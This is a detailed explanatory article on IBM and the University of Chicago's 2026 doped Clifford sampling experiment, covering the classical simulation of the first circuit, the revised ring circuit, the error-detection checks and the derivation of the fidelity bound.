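# Can classical computers reproduce IBM's August 2026 quantum sampling experiment?

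## What was announced, and what has happened to the claim

Doped Clifford sampling is a benchmark task in which a quantum computer runs one circuit of randomly chosen operations many times, and each run produces a string of 0s and 1s. The test is whether an ordinary ("classical") computer could produce strings with the same statistics in a reasonable time. IBM and the University of Chicago announced on 30 July 2026 that an IBM processor had completed the task with a 70-qubit circuit in about 15 minutes, and that the computation was beyond the "practical reach of classical computers" (IBM, 2026).

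The claim no longer stands for that first circuit. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (August 2026) reported simulating it in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors (GPUs). The experimenters then ran a revised 64-qubit circuit with a different shape. No classical simulation of the revised circuit is known, and simulating it is infeasible with known methods, according to published estimates.

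### Qubits, gates and samples

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, but before the measurement its state is a combination of the two, each with a complex number called an amplitude. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. If U is the whole circuit and all the qubits start at 0, the amplitude of a string x is ψ(x) = ⟨x|U|0ⁿ⟩, and the probability of reading out x is p(x) = |ψ(x)|². Measuring the register yields one string, called a sample, and destroys the original state, so the experimenters have to run the circuit again for each new sample.

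A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two contributions to the same string can cancel, unlike probabilities. The two-qubit gate in IBM's circuits is the CZ gate, which flips the sign of the amplitude of every string in which both qubits are 1. If each qubit starts in an even mix of 0 and 1, the gate leaves them entangled, meaning that the pair can't be fully described by describing each qubit separately. A classical computer could store 70 unentangled qubits as 70 short records, but the direct approach to entangled qubits is to store a list of 2⁷⁰ amplitudes, about 1.2 × 10²¹, which would fill more than nine billion terabytes at eight bytes each. Even 64 qubits would need nearly 150 million terabytes. A classical simulation therefore has to avoid storing the full list.

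Such a way exists for one large class of circuits. It starts from the Pauli operators, the simplest operations on a qubit: X swaps 0 and 1, Z flips the sign of the amplitude of 1, and Y does both, up to a constant factor. Clifford gates, which include CZ, are the gates that turn every Pauli operator into another Pauli operator. A state of n qubits made by Clifford gates alone is called a stabilizer state, and n Pauli operators that leave it unchanged are enough to identify it. For example, the entangled pair with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 is the only two-qubit state that stays the same both when X acts on each qubit and when Z acts on each qubit. A classical computer can therefore follow a 70-qubit Clifford circuit by updating 70 Pauli operators gate by gate, however entangled the state becomes.

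T gates complicate this bookkeeping. A T gate rotates the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a full turn in the complex plane, and it converts the operator X into (X + Y)/√2, a sum of two Pauli operators. Further T gates can split the terms again, and the computation required by the known general methods built on Clifford bookkeeping grows exponentially with the number of T gates. "Doping" means inserting T gates into a random Clifford circuit to make it harder to simulate with these methods.

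The same operators describe noise. An unwanted X, Y or Z on a qubit in the middle of a run is a Pauli error. Clifford gates turn Pauli operators into Pauli operators, so one can calculate where in the circuit the error will show up. The experimenters use this to detect errors by coupling extra qubits to the data qubits at several moments of the circuit (spacetime checks). They keep only the runs in which no check detects an error (post-selection). The state produced in those runs is still imperfect. Its fidelity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how closely it matches the ideal state.

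### Why anyone samples from random circuits

Hangleiter's *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) calls the sampling task "(nearly) useless", and Manabe and colleagues describe random circuit sampling, from which IBM's task derives, as a controlled benchmark rather than an application. The task is attractive because it requires little of the quantum computer. Lecture slides by Fefferman, a Chicago computer scientist and co-author of the experiment, describe the whole procedure: set every qubit to 0, apply the random circuit, and measure every qubit. Useful algorithms need far more. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) cites an estimate that breaking a standard RSA-2048 encryption key would take roughly 1,400 error-corrected qubits, built from close to a million physical ones, and billions of non-Clifford gates.

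Sampling is where quantum and classical computers can now compete. Google first claimed to have beaten classical computers at it in 2019, using 53 qubits and 20 layers of gates, and estimated that a classical computer would need 10,000 years for the same task. IBM responded with a classical method that it expected to take about two and a half days on the Summit supercomputer. A group at the University of Science and Technology of China made a similar claim with 60 qubits in 2021, as did Google with 70 in 2023. Several classical methods later reproduced the results of IBM's own 127-qubit experiment of 2023, which estimated physical quantities instead of drawing samples.

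Scoring the samples from these experiments requires their ideal probabilities, so a circuit too hard to simulate is also too hard to score. Experimenters therefore scored smaller or simplified circuits and extrapolated, an approach that IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* dismisses as a "proxy of a proxy". IBM and Chicago used doped Clifford sampling to address this problem. The circuit is easy to simulate without its T gates, so the team could measure the fidelity of that version and, under stated assumptions about the noise, derive a lower bound on the fidelity of the full circuit.

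### The announcement of 30 July

The experimenters' paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, went online as a preprint on 28 July 2026. IBM and its partners held a news conference the same day, and the press release followed on 30 July. The announcement also included two other papers, led by the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq respectively. Both report estimates of physical quantities, and neither involves doped Clifford sampling. Nothing that happened to the first circuit affects their results.

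In the opening sentence of its press release, IBM places the computation beyond "leading classical simulation methods", meaning the algorithms that people had tried or whose computing requirements they had estimated. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, made the stronger claim in the release that it was beyond the practical reach of classical computers in general, adding: "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." Quantum advantage usually means the point at which a quantum computer beats every classical method at some task in a way that others can validate. The experimenters were more cautious in the preprint. According to PostQuantum, a consultant's site that reviewed the first version when it appeared, they acknowledged that better algorithms might simulate the circuit faster.

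IBM also said that the team had proved the new task hard by the same criteria as random circuit sampling, and the University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* repeats this. Proofs of this type concern how the computation needed grows as circuits get larger without limit. They don't establish how much computation any single circuit needs, so they don't prove that no classical computer can simulate the 70-qubit circuit.

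IBM's press release also refers to "70 logical qubits", a term that usually means qubits under continuous error correction. In this experiment, the checks only detect errors, and the experimenters discard the affected runs rather than correct the errors.

### The August simulation and the second version

Hidetaka Manabe and Feng Pan of the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Hanfeng Gu of the chip maker NVIDIA exploited the layout of the first circuit, an open chain in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. They calculated along the chain from one end to the other instead of forward in time, which they call a standard idea in their field. Their new contribution was a precise schedule for circuits of this shape, which let them simulate the first circuit on existing hardware.

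Manabe and colleagues computed the exact ideal probability of each of IBM's 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes on GPUs. They project that producing a set of comparable quality would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes on the quantum processor. The 10.6 minutes has not been measured, but either time puts the first circuit within practical reach of classical computers. Their results also support IBM's claim that the samples were accurate, because the score they computed from the exact probabilities is compatible with the fidelity bound that the experimenters had derived without those probabilities.

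The experimenters responded with a second version of their paper, in which the revised circuit replaces the first. Its data qubits form a closed ring, which removes the computationally easy route along the chain. The second version cites the simulation, so it dates from August 2026 at the earliest.

| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of data qubits | open chain | ring |
| Data qubits | 70 | 64 |
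| Total qubits, including checks | 97 | 76 |
| Entangling layers | 70 | 73 |
| CZ gates between data qubits | 2,415 | 2,336 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Lower bound on fidelity, at 95% confidence | 0.284 | 0.349 |
| Status | simulated classically in August 2026 | no known classical simulation |

The CZ count for the revised circuit follows from its shape, because a ring of 64 qubits has room for 32 CZ gates in each of the 73 layers. The 2,051 samples and the run time of 16.1 minutes, which IBM's press release gave as about 15, are for the first circuit only. The revised circuit is smaller by most of the counts in the table, and the argument that it is harder to simulate classically depends on the ring.

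Manabe and colleagues judge the revised circuit infeasible to simulate with the exact methods they considered, and the experimenters agree. These opinions are not independent, because all three people who simulated the first circuit also co-wrote the second version of the experimenters' paper. Their first simulation tested other people's claim, and the result went against it, but they are now assessing an experiment that carries their own names. Their method and their formulas for the computing resources required are public, so an outsider can redo the estimate. No group without a stake in the outcome has yet made a determined attempt to simulate the revised circuit.

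The announcement came in July, but people often date the whole episode to August because much of the coverage ran a few days later and the simulation came later that month. Davison (2026) carried IBM's text in *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* on 3 August, and TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026) appeared on 4 August.

### How experts received it

Most of the published reaction came within days of the announcement, before the simulation, so it concerns the first circuit. In *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (31 July), Live Science said the experiments seemed to show a clear advantage but warned that classical methods had overtaken most earlier claims of this kind. Abhinav Kandala of IBM told the magazine, "The classical back-and-forth — that'll keep going on, I think."

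The magazine IEEE Spectrum asked two physicists who work on the theory of sampling for comment. According to PostQuantum, Jens Eisert of the Free University of Berlin said that confidence in quantum advantage builds gradually, with no single threshold. Dominik Hangleiter of ETH Zurich approved of how modestly the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers present their case, but his remark does not extend to the sampling experiment. At two earlier talks, Hangleiter had asked his audiences, mostly physicists, whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage. He had been sure that they would overwhelmingly say yes, but they did not.

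The sharpest exchange took place shortly before the announcement. Amit Hagar, a philosopher, had argued in a preprint that, for every flagship demonstration on today's noisy machines but one, someone had within eighteen months reproduced it classically, shown that it rested on an easy structure, or proved a theorem that covered it. Hagar's explanation was that classical algorithms exploit the same features that let noisy hardware run a circuit well, such as low depth and interactions only between neighbours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in a blog post, *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, that sampling experiments had for about two years gone beyond what existing computers can easily simulate, "absent a breakthrough in classical algorithms".

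A classical method reproduced the first circuit's output in the way Hagar describes, in weeks rather than months, by exploiting the circuit's geometry. This does little to weaken Aaronson's position. He was defending deep random circuits of around 100 qubits on machines built by Google and Quantinuum, and a method that depends on an open chain doesn't help with circuits that have more complex connections. The revised circuit is between the two cases, since it is still nearly one-dimensional but has no loose end.

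### The public tracker

IBM, Algorithmiq, the Flatiron Institute and BlueQubit helped launch the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public list on GitHub, in November 2025. Anyone can post a hard problem with a quantum result, and anyone else can post a classical method that matches it. IBM has counted 30 submissions. The doped Clifford challenge opened on the tracker on 9 July 2026, three weeks before the announcement, and the press release links to the circuits and their results in issue 228.

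The tracker made a weaker claim for the first circuit than the press release did. According to PostQuantum, at the end of July the tracker listed all three of IBM's new results as active candidates that needed further benchmarking. The later simulation of the first circuit relied on the circuit and output strings that IBM had released.

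## The processor, the circuit and the 15-minute run

The revised circuit ran on IBM Boston, a Heron R3 processor whose qubits are superconducting electrical circuits that respond to microwave pulses. According to IBM's *Processor types*, "Heron" refers to a family of processors with a given size and pattern of connections, and "R3" to a design revision within that family. IBM lists Boston with 156 qubits. They are linked by 176 physical connections, called couplers, and a CZ gate can act only on two qubits that share a coupler. The couplers form a "heavy-hex" pattern of hexagons, with a qubit at each corner and another halfway along each side, so no qubit has more than three neighbours.

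In IBM's *Our first Nighthawk QPU and latest Heron QPU are now available* (2026), the company called Boston its best-performing Heron R3 and reported that 57 of the 176 couplers had gate errors below 0.1%. The experiment needed 76 qubits in a particular arrangement, so it could not use the best couplers alone. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, give these values for the 76 qubits at the start of their main experiment:

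| Property | 64 data qubits: mean (range) | 12 check qubits: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a one-qubit pulse | 0.021% (0.008–0.096%) | 0.021% (0.012–0.047%) |
| Error of a CZ gate | 0.18% (0.07–0.61%) | 0.15% (0.08–0.25%) |
| Readout error | 0.43% (0.07–1.95%) | 0.46% (0.17–1.27%) |
| T1 (microseconds) | 247 (45–366) | 239 (44–312) |
| T2 (microseconds) | 293 (69–487) | 274 (89–380) |

T1 is the typical time a qubit in state 1 takes to decay to 0. T2 is the time for which the amplitudes of 0 and 1 keep a definite relative phase. A CZ gate normally takes 68 nanoseconds, so a typical qubit holds its state long enough for thousands of gates.

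Gate errors are a bigger problem because there are so many gates. The revised circuit has 2,336 CZ gates between data qubits. At an error rate of 0.18% each, they would cause about four errors per run, and roughly 1.5% of runs would have no CZ error. When the experimenters ran the circuit without checks, they measured a fidelity of only 0.0029, because qubits also deteriorate while they wait and readout adds errors.

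### Choosing the ring

The data qubits take part in most of the gates, so the experimenters chose the ring first and then looked for check qubits next to it. They excluded every qubit with a one-qubit gate error above 0.5% or a readout error above 2.5%, and every coupler with an error above 1% or a gate time above 98 nanoseconds. They then searched the remaining qubits for nine layouts with a low total error and many possible check qubits. Gates that run side by side disturb one another by an amount that depends on the layout, so the experimenters measured the errors again on each of the nine layouts before ranking them.

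In a line of qubits on this chip, qubits with two neighbours alternate with qubits with three. A check qubit fits only beside a qubit with a third neighbour, and the chosen ring had 19 usable places. In simulations, some of the 19 checks left the share of runs that passed unchanged, and their extra gates introduced errors that slightly lowered the fidelity. The experimenters kept 12 of the 19.

### Building the circuit

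The circuit begins with a Hadamard gate on every data qubit. This gate turns a 0 into an even mix of 0 and 1, and it swaps the roles of the Pauli operators X and Z. The circuit then applies 73 layers of CZ gates, which alternate between two patterns. With the qubits numbered 1 to 64 around the ring, one pattern pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 63 with 64. The other pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, ending with 64 and 1. A change to one qubit can spread by one place per layer in each direction, so it takes about 32 layers to reach the far side of the ring.

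After each CZ layer, every qubit receives one of two one-qubit Clifford gates, chosen at random. One is √X, which makes an X when applied twice, and the other is S followed by √X, where S is the Clifford gate that two successive T gates produce. Without these one-qubit gates, the 73 alternating CZ layers would reduce to a single layer, because CZ gates can be applied in any order and applying the same one twice does nothing. A last round of one-qubit Clifford gates brings the state into a standard form called a graph state, which is fully described by a drawing of dots (the qubits) and lines (CZ gates between them).

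The circuit has 73 layers, slightly more than its 64 qubits, so that it can reach the most entangled states that 64 qubits allow. Martiel and colleagues cite a forthcoming proof that n layers are enough to prepare any graph state on a ring of n qubits. The experimenters found that the random circuit comes close to the most entangled states.

The design so far is a Clifford circuit. The full circuit adds 308 CZ gates that connect the check qubits, bringing the CZ total to 2,644, and the 314 T gates.

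### A spacetime check on two qubits

Take two data qubits, A and B, which both start at 0. A Hadamard gate acts on each of them, and then a CZ gate acts on the pair. Now insert two extra Pauli operators: a Z on B just before the CZ gate, and an X on A just after it. One can find their joint effect by moving them back to the start of the circuit. A Z passes through a CZ gate unchanged, but an X on one qubit picks up a Z on the other:

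CZ · X_A · CZ = X_A Z_B

Moving the X on A back through the CZ gate turns it into an X on A and a Z on B. The other inserted operator is also a Z on B, so the two Zs cancel and leave only the X on A. Moving that X back through the Hadamard gate turns it into a Z on A at the start of the circuit. A Z only flips the sign of the amplitude of 1, and A starts at 0, so the Z has no effect. The two inserted operators together therefore leave the output unchanged, which makes them a valid check.

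A third qubit, which starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, measures the check. It is coupled to B and later to A so that the two operators act only in the part of the state where the third qubit is 1. In an error-free run the operators have no net effect, so the two parts of the state stay the same and the third qubit reads 0 after a final Hadamard gate. If certain errors give the two parts opposite signs, the third qubit reads 1.

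Tracing the check back through the circuit gives an operator at each place. An error triggers the check if it anticommutes with the operator at the place where it occurs, meaning that swapping the order of the two changes the sign. Two different Pauli operators on the same qubit anticommute.

| Place | Traced operator | Errors detected | T gate allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the Hadamard gate | Z | X, Y | yes |
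| A, from the Hadamard gate to the inserted X | X | Y, Z | no |
| B, before the inserted Z | none | none | yes |
| B, between the inserted Z and the CZ gate | Z | X, Y | yes |
| B, after the CZ gate | none | none | yes |

For example, an X error on B just before the CZ gate becomes an X on B and a Z on A, and the check detects the Z through its coupling to A. However, an X error on A just after the CZ gate damages the state without triggering the check. A real circuit therefore needs several checks that miss different errors.

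In the experiment, each check acts on a single data qubit at many moments. Each coupling uses one CZ gate, so the 12 checks, with 308 gates in total, average about 26 couplings each. The couplings can stay local because the circuit spreads errors from distant qubits to the place where a check can detect them. Together, the 12 checks detect 93% of all single errors.

Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had developed this method a year earlier in *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes* (2025). An older approach measures properties of the whole state at one moment, which requires long chains of gates when each qubit has few neighbours. In their noisy simulation of a 26-qubit circuit, about a thousand times as many runs passed when the checks were spread over time as when they were made at the end. They then tested random Clifford circuits with up to 50 data qubits and 2,450 CZ gates on Heron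 processors, where the checks raised the fidelity by a factor of up to 236.

Finding a good check is a search problem with no efficient general solution. For each check qubit, the experimenters' program picks two random moments on the neighbouring data qubit and tries all nine pairs of Pauli operators there. For each pair, it adds more operators one at a time until the operators together have no effect. It repeats this a thousand times, producing up to 9,000 candidates, and keeps the one that would leave the least noise undetected. The procedure does not guarantee that the checks detect every error up to a given size, as a conventional error-correcting code would.

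### Where the T gates go

A T gate is a combination of doing nothing and applying a Z. Apart from an overall phase, which has no observable effect,

T = cos(π/8) · I − i · sin(π/8) · Z,

where I stands for doing nothing. If Z commutes with a check's traced operator at some place, neither term affects the check, and a T gate there is invisible to it. If Z anticommutes with the traced operator, the second term triggers the check. In the two-qubit example, a T gate on A after the Hadamard gate would make an error-free run fail about 15% of the time, which is the square of sin(π/8). The rule for the full circuit is therefore that a T gate may go wherever Z commutes with the traced operators of all 12 checks.

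This rule allows T gates exactly where the checks can't detect a stray Z error, so better coverage against Z errors leaves fewer places for T gates.

Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had found that the number of valid checks falls exponentially as a circuit gains non-Clifford gates, so a circuit full of T gates would have few checks. For the new experiment, the team therefore fixed the Clifford circuit first, then chose the checks, and then looked for places where those checks allowed T gates.

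The experimenters considered placing T gates only directly after a CZ gate between data qubits, which gave 4,672 possible places. They then removed T gates that would not make the circuit harder to simulate. Some would, in effect, act on qubits that are still 0. Others would change only the phases of the final amplitudes, which measurement doesn't reveal. The rest were pairs that the circuit would merge into a single S gate, which is a Clifford gate and adds no difficulty, so the experimenters deleted one of each pair. They repeated the pruning until no such case remained. This left 314 T gates, the maximum for this circuit and these checks, in about 7% of the places considered.

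Most layers of the circuit have only a few T gates, and the density rises towards the end, presumably because fewer traced operators extend that far. To test whether this uneven placement makes the circuit easier to simulate, the experimenters used a standard measure of how far a state is from any stabilizer state. For 20-qubit circuits with 100 T gates, the lowest value with restricted placement was 17.66 and the highest with free placement was 18.00, so the restriction makes little difference, at least at that size. Placing T gates inside the circuit also allows their number to grow with the square of the number of qubits. Earlier proposals put non-Clifford operations only at the start or end of a Clifford circuit, which limited them to growing in proportion to the number of qubits.

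On this hardware the T gates add almost no noise, because the control software performs them without a pulse. A microwave pulse turns a qubit about an axis, and the phase of the pulse sets the direction of that axis. A T gate turns the qubit by an eighth of a circle about the Z axis. Shifting the phase of every later pulse by that amount has the same effect, so the software records the shift instead. The remaining error comes from instability in the reference oscillator, and the experimenters cite an estimate of less than one part in 100 million for this error.

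With the same trick, the circuits with and without T gates use identical pulse schedules and differ only in the recorded phases. If the T gates were noisy, fewer runs should pass the checks when T gates are present. The pass rate was 0.040% with T gates and 0.038% without, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. This comparison can't rule out pure Z errors at the T gates, because the checks are built in a way that can't detect them, but a gate without a pulse has no obvious way to cause such errors.

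### 3.5 million runs for 1,389 samples

The experimenters ran the revised circuit 3.5 million times and kept 1,389 samples, or one run in about 2,500.

The team's analysis assumes random Pauli errors, so they took several steps to make the noise fit that assumption. Real gate errors are often systematic, such as a pulse that always turns the qubit slightly too far. The team therefore placed random Pauli operators around the CZ gates, chosen to cancel in an error-free run, and used 50 different sets of them. Over many sets, systematic errors average out into random ones. The team also applied additional pulses to protect idle qubits, measured neighbouring qubits outside the circuit to detect correlated faults, and discarded suspicious runs. This extra test typically improves the fidelity by 10% but removes 15% of the runs.

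Martiel and colleagues give three different run times for the 1,389 samples: 14 minutes in the main text, 14.5 minutes in a figure caption and 972 seconds, or 16.2 minutes, in the supplement. Most of this time is waiting. The processor pauses for 250 microseconds between runs, and the pauses alone come to

3,500,000 × 250 microseconds = 875 seconds ≈ 14.6 minutes.

The experimenters don't explain the 14.5-minute figure, but the pauses alone add up to almost exactly that, and 14 minutes looks like the same figure rounded down. The 972 seconds come from IBM's software, which records how long the device was in use, and the experimenters divided that time among the parts of the experiment in proportion to the number of runs. This leaves about 28 microseconds per run for everything except the pause. The 73 CZ layers take at least 5 microseconds, and the rest goes to other gates, readout and overheads.

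The longer figure is the right one for comparisons with the first circuit. PostQuantum put the first experiment at roughly 3.5 million runs. It took 16.1 minutes, or 276 microseconds per run, compared with 278 for the revised circuit. Measured the same way, the two experiments took practically the same time.

Users can set the pause anywhere from 20 to 2,000 microseconds on Heron processors, according to IBM's *Increase in repetition delay time maximum* (2026). The processor resets its qubits to 0 before each run, but the reset is imperfect, and the pause reduces the resulting errors, according to IBM's *Qubit initialization*. At 250 microseconds, the pause is about as long as the average T1, so most qubits still in state 1 have time to decay. With the shortest pause, 3.5 million runs would take less than three minutes, but poorer resets would probably lower the fidelity.

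The three run times exclude preparation. The team first had to find the ring, then recalibrate the pulses and readout for the chosen qubits before each experiment. The times also exclude the fidelity measurement, for which the team ran the circuit without T gates 20 million times in 5,551 seconds, about an hour and a half. Two control measurements of the same length tested whether inserting gates at the chosen places changed the fidelity.

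The team interleaved all these runs with the sampling runs so that slow changes in the hardware would affect them equally. The whole experiment took nearly five hours of device time, of which sampling accounts for 5.5%. Producing the samples together with a measured fidelity takes at least 109 minutes, the time for the sampling and the main fidelity measurement. The extra time matters little for the revised circuit because the estimated classical computation is so large, but it would matter if the quantum and classical methods were close in speed.

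### What the checks gain and what they cost

Spacetime checks raised the fidelity of the Clifford version of the revised circuit from 0.0029 to 0.38, a gain of 131 times. In the experimenters' simulations, this corresponds to an effective error of about 0.02% per CZ gate, a tenth of the physical error. The checks also make the sampling rate 990 times lower. The test for correlated faults alone lets through only 41% of runs, and adding the checks reduces that share to 0.04%.

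These two factors also indicate roughly how much noise the checks themselves introduce. A perfect filter, which removed only faulty runs and added no errors, would keep one run in 131 to raise the fidelity 131 times. That is 7.6 times as many as the experiment kept. The extra discarded runs would have been good without the checks, but failed because of the additional gates, the longer waiting times or a misread check qubit.

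The filter also lets some bad runs through. A run with so many errors that all 12 check results are effectively random still has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing. That isn't far below the share of all runs that pass, 1 in 2,500, which helps explain why the fidelity of the kept runs is well below 1.

The gain in fidelity still outweighs the loss in rate. The number of samples needed to distinguish the output of a state with fidelity F from purely random strings grows roughly as 1/F². A fidelity 131 times higher therefore reduces that number by a factor of about 17,000, far more than the 990-fold loss in rate. The remaining 1.4 samples per second is usable because superconducting processors repeat a circuit quickly. The experimenters note that, even after the slowdown, such processors are faster than trapped-ion or neutral-atom machines.

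### Error detection and "logical qubits"

In its press release on the first circuit, IBM credited "a new error correction method" and called the experiment one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction. Error correction means undoing an error during the run so that the computation can continue, and IBM did not do this with either circuit. In a blog post the same day, IBM correctly described discarding runs as post-selection, but again used the term error correction for the structure of the circuit.

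An error-corrected computer spreads each logical qubit over many physical qubits, so that the failure of one does no harm. In IBM's experiments, each logical qubit is a single physical data qubit, and "logical" means that checks monitor its circuit. The revised circuit has 64 of these logical qubits and uses 76 physical qubits in total.

Error correction can in principle keep a computation going for as long as necessary if physical errors are rare enough, but with error detection, the share of usable runs shrinks exponentially as the number of gates grows. If 1 run in 2,500 passes the checks now, a circuit twice as long, with the same error rates and comparable checks, would pass about once in six million runs. The 3.5 million runs of this experiment would probably yield no sample. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't be scaled up indefinitely, and look to better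 hardware and fault-tolerant codes for larger experiments.

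## How accurate the samples are, and what a classical rival must match

The quantum processor's samples are imperfect, so a classical rival only has to match their fidelity, which is at least 0.349 for the revised circuit. That fidelity determines how much classical computation a fair comparison requires.

### Why fidelity sets the workload

Villalonga, Boixo and colleagues (2019), in *A flexible high-performance simulator for verifying and benchmarking quantum circuits*, treat the output of a noisy random circuit as a mixture:

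ρ = F · |ψ⟩⟨ψ| + (1 − F) · I/2ⁿ

Here ρ is the noisy state, |ψ⟩⟨ψ| is the ideal state, F is the fidelity, and I/2ⁿ is a state that yields every string of n bits with equal probability. To imitate this mixture, a rival can compute an exact sample with probability F for each string and otherwise output n random bits, which takes almost no computation. Producing N samples at fidelity F therefore takes about as much computation as producing N × F exact samples.

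For the revised circuit, the workload is

1,389 × 0.349 ≈ 485 exact samples,

and random strings make up the other 904. The processor needed 972 seconds for its samples, so a rival would have to compute one exact sample every two seconds to keep pace. Manabe and colleagues used the same formula for the first circuit, where 2,051 samples at a fidelity of 0.284 amount to 583 exact ones.

The formula compares the two sets of strings by fidelity alone. The processor's faulty strings are not completely random, since an error late in a run may change only a few bits. The rival's mixture matches the processor's output in fidelity but not in its pattern of errors.

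Low fidelity greatly reduces the computation needed for classical sampling. Kalachev, Panteleev and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity*, simulated Google's 53-qubit circuit of 2019 and aimed for a million samples at a fidelity of 0.2%. By the formula, those are equivalent to only 2,000 exact samples, a 500-fold reduction. At a fidelity of 0.349, the reduction is less than threefold. The revised circuit still requires only 485 exact samples, so it can be harder to simulate than Google's only if each exact sample takes far more computation.

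A rival can also introduce the permitted inaccuracy inside the computation. Kalachev and colleagues split the calculation of each amplitude into many parts and added up only a fraction F of them, which gave a fidelity of about F for a fraction F of the work. This saves as much work as using random strings, but a rival can't get the full saving from both methods at once.

Martiel and colleagues tried a different shortcut, replacing some T gates with Clifford S gates. Each replacement multiplies the fidelity by about 0.85, so they could replace only five of the 314 T gates before the fidelity fell below that of the experiment. They estimate that a more efficient replacement would remove up to 12, which would still leave more than 300.

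### Measuring the fidelity without T gates

Nobody can measure the fidelity of the full revised circuit directly. The experimenters used direct fidelity estimation to measure the fidelity of the same circuit without T gates, then worked out how much the T gates could lower it.

Without T gates, the ideal output is a stabilizer state. The 64 Pauli operators that identify this state also leave it unchanged when one multiplies any of them together. This gives 2⁶⁴ operators, called the stabilizers of the state, and in the ideal state a measurement of any of them always gives +1. The fidelity of the real state is the average of their measured values:

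F = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ ⟨P⟩,

where the sum runs over all the stabilizers P, and ⟨P⟩ is the average result of measuring P many times.

The entangled pair with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 shows how this works. It has four stabilizers: "do nothing", XX (X on both qubits), ZZ and −YY. Suppose a stray Z hits one qubit in 20% of runs. The error reverses the results for XX and −YY but not for ZZ, so the four averages, in that order, are 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.8, which is the fraction of runs without an error.

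The experimenters could not measure all 2⁶⁴ stabilizers, so they drew 80 at random and ran the circuit 250,000 times for each. A random selection is enough, as in an opinion poll. Because each stabilizer's value lies between −1 and 1, the number needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of qubits. At the end of every run, one-qubit gates turned each X or Y in the stabilizer into a Z. Multiplying the readout results, with each 0 counted as +1 and each 1 as −1, then gave the stabilizer's value.

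For each stabilizer, only about 96 of the 250,000 runs passed the checks. Over all 80 stabilizers, the accepted runs gave a fidelity of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.01. This step needs no assumption about the noise.

Readout errors lower the result, because misreading one qubit reverses the product. After correcting for these errors, the experimenters estimate that the state itself had a fidelity of 0.55(2). They base their bound on the uncorrected 0.38, which is more suitable for comparison with a classical rival because readout errors also introduce errors into the samples.

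### What the T gates can change

Because the T gates commute with the spacetime checks, they do not change which errors the checks detect. If the noise is also the same with and without T gates, the accepted runs contain the same errors with the same probabilities.

In the circuit without T gates, a Pauli error that passes the checks becomes a Pauli operator at the output. That operator either leaves the stabilizer state unchanged or turns it into a state that has fidelity 0 with the correct one. The fidelity without T gates, F₁, is therefore the share of accepted runs with no error or a harmless one.

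T gates make no difference to the error-free runs, but they can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. For example, an X error on both qubits of the entangled pair swaps 00 and 11, which leaves the state unchanged. If a T gate acts on one of the qubits first, the amplitudes of 00 and 11 have different phases, and the same swap produces a state with a fidelity of only 0.5.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every harmless error becomes completely harmful. It also ignores any harmful errors that T gates make less damaging, since those could only raise the fidelity. This gives the inequality

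F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless error | accepted run),

where F₂ is the fidelity with T gates. Suppose, for example, that 370 of 1,000 accepted runs had no error, 10 had a harmless error and 620 had a harmful one. The fidelity without T gates would be 0.38, and T gates could lower it to 0.37 at most.

Harmless errors are rare because a random circuit spreads almost every error into a random-looking Pauli operator over all the qubits, and only about one in 2⁶⁴ of these operators leaves the output state unchanged. Most harmless errors occur near the start of the circuit, before they have spread. For example, a Z error on a qubit that is still 0 does nothing. The number of places where an error would be harmless grows as the number of qubits n, while the total number of places where an error can occur grows as n², so the harmless share shrinks as the circuit grows.

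To estimate the share of harmless errors among accepted runs of the revised circuit, the experimenters simulated random Pauli errors in the version without T gates, which a classical computer can simulate quickly. They varied the strength of the noise and its mix of X, Y and Z errors, and recorded which errors passed the checks and which left the output unchanged. The largest share they found was 0.010(1).

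To obtain the final number, they subtracted the upper confidence limit of this loss from the lower confidence limit of the measured fidelity, with 97.5% confidence for each. With the rounded values, this gives

(0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01) − (0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001) ≈ 0.348,

and the unrounded data give 0.349. The combined confidence is 95%.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The derivation assumes that the T gates add no noise, that the same noise affects both versions of the circuit, and that this noise consists of random Pauli errors. The errors may be strong, uneven across the chip, and correlated in space and time. These assumptions are weaker than those behind most earlier fidelity estimates for sampling experiments, but the result still depends on trusting the device.

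The random Pauli operators around the CZ gates turn systematic errors into exactly random ones only when averaged over all possible sets of operators, and the experimenters used 50 sets. So few runs passed the checks that, for some stabilizers, as many as 14 of the 50 sets contributed no accepted runs. When the experimenters simulated a 16-qubit circuit with systematic errors, the fidelity stayed within the bound even without the random operators.

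They also give a proof that harmless errors become rare as circuits of this type grow. It assumes that the noise does not depend on which random one-qubit gates the circuit contains, and some of its steps about how several errors combine are treated as plausible but not proved. The bound for the revised circuit does not rely on these steps because it uses the simulated share of harmless errors, which depends on the noise models the experimenters chose to simulate.

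### Tests with other gates in the same places

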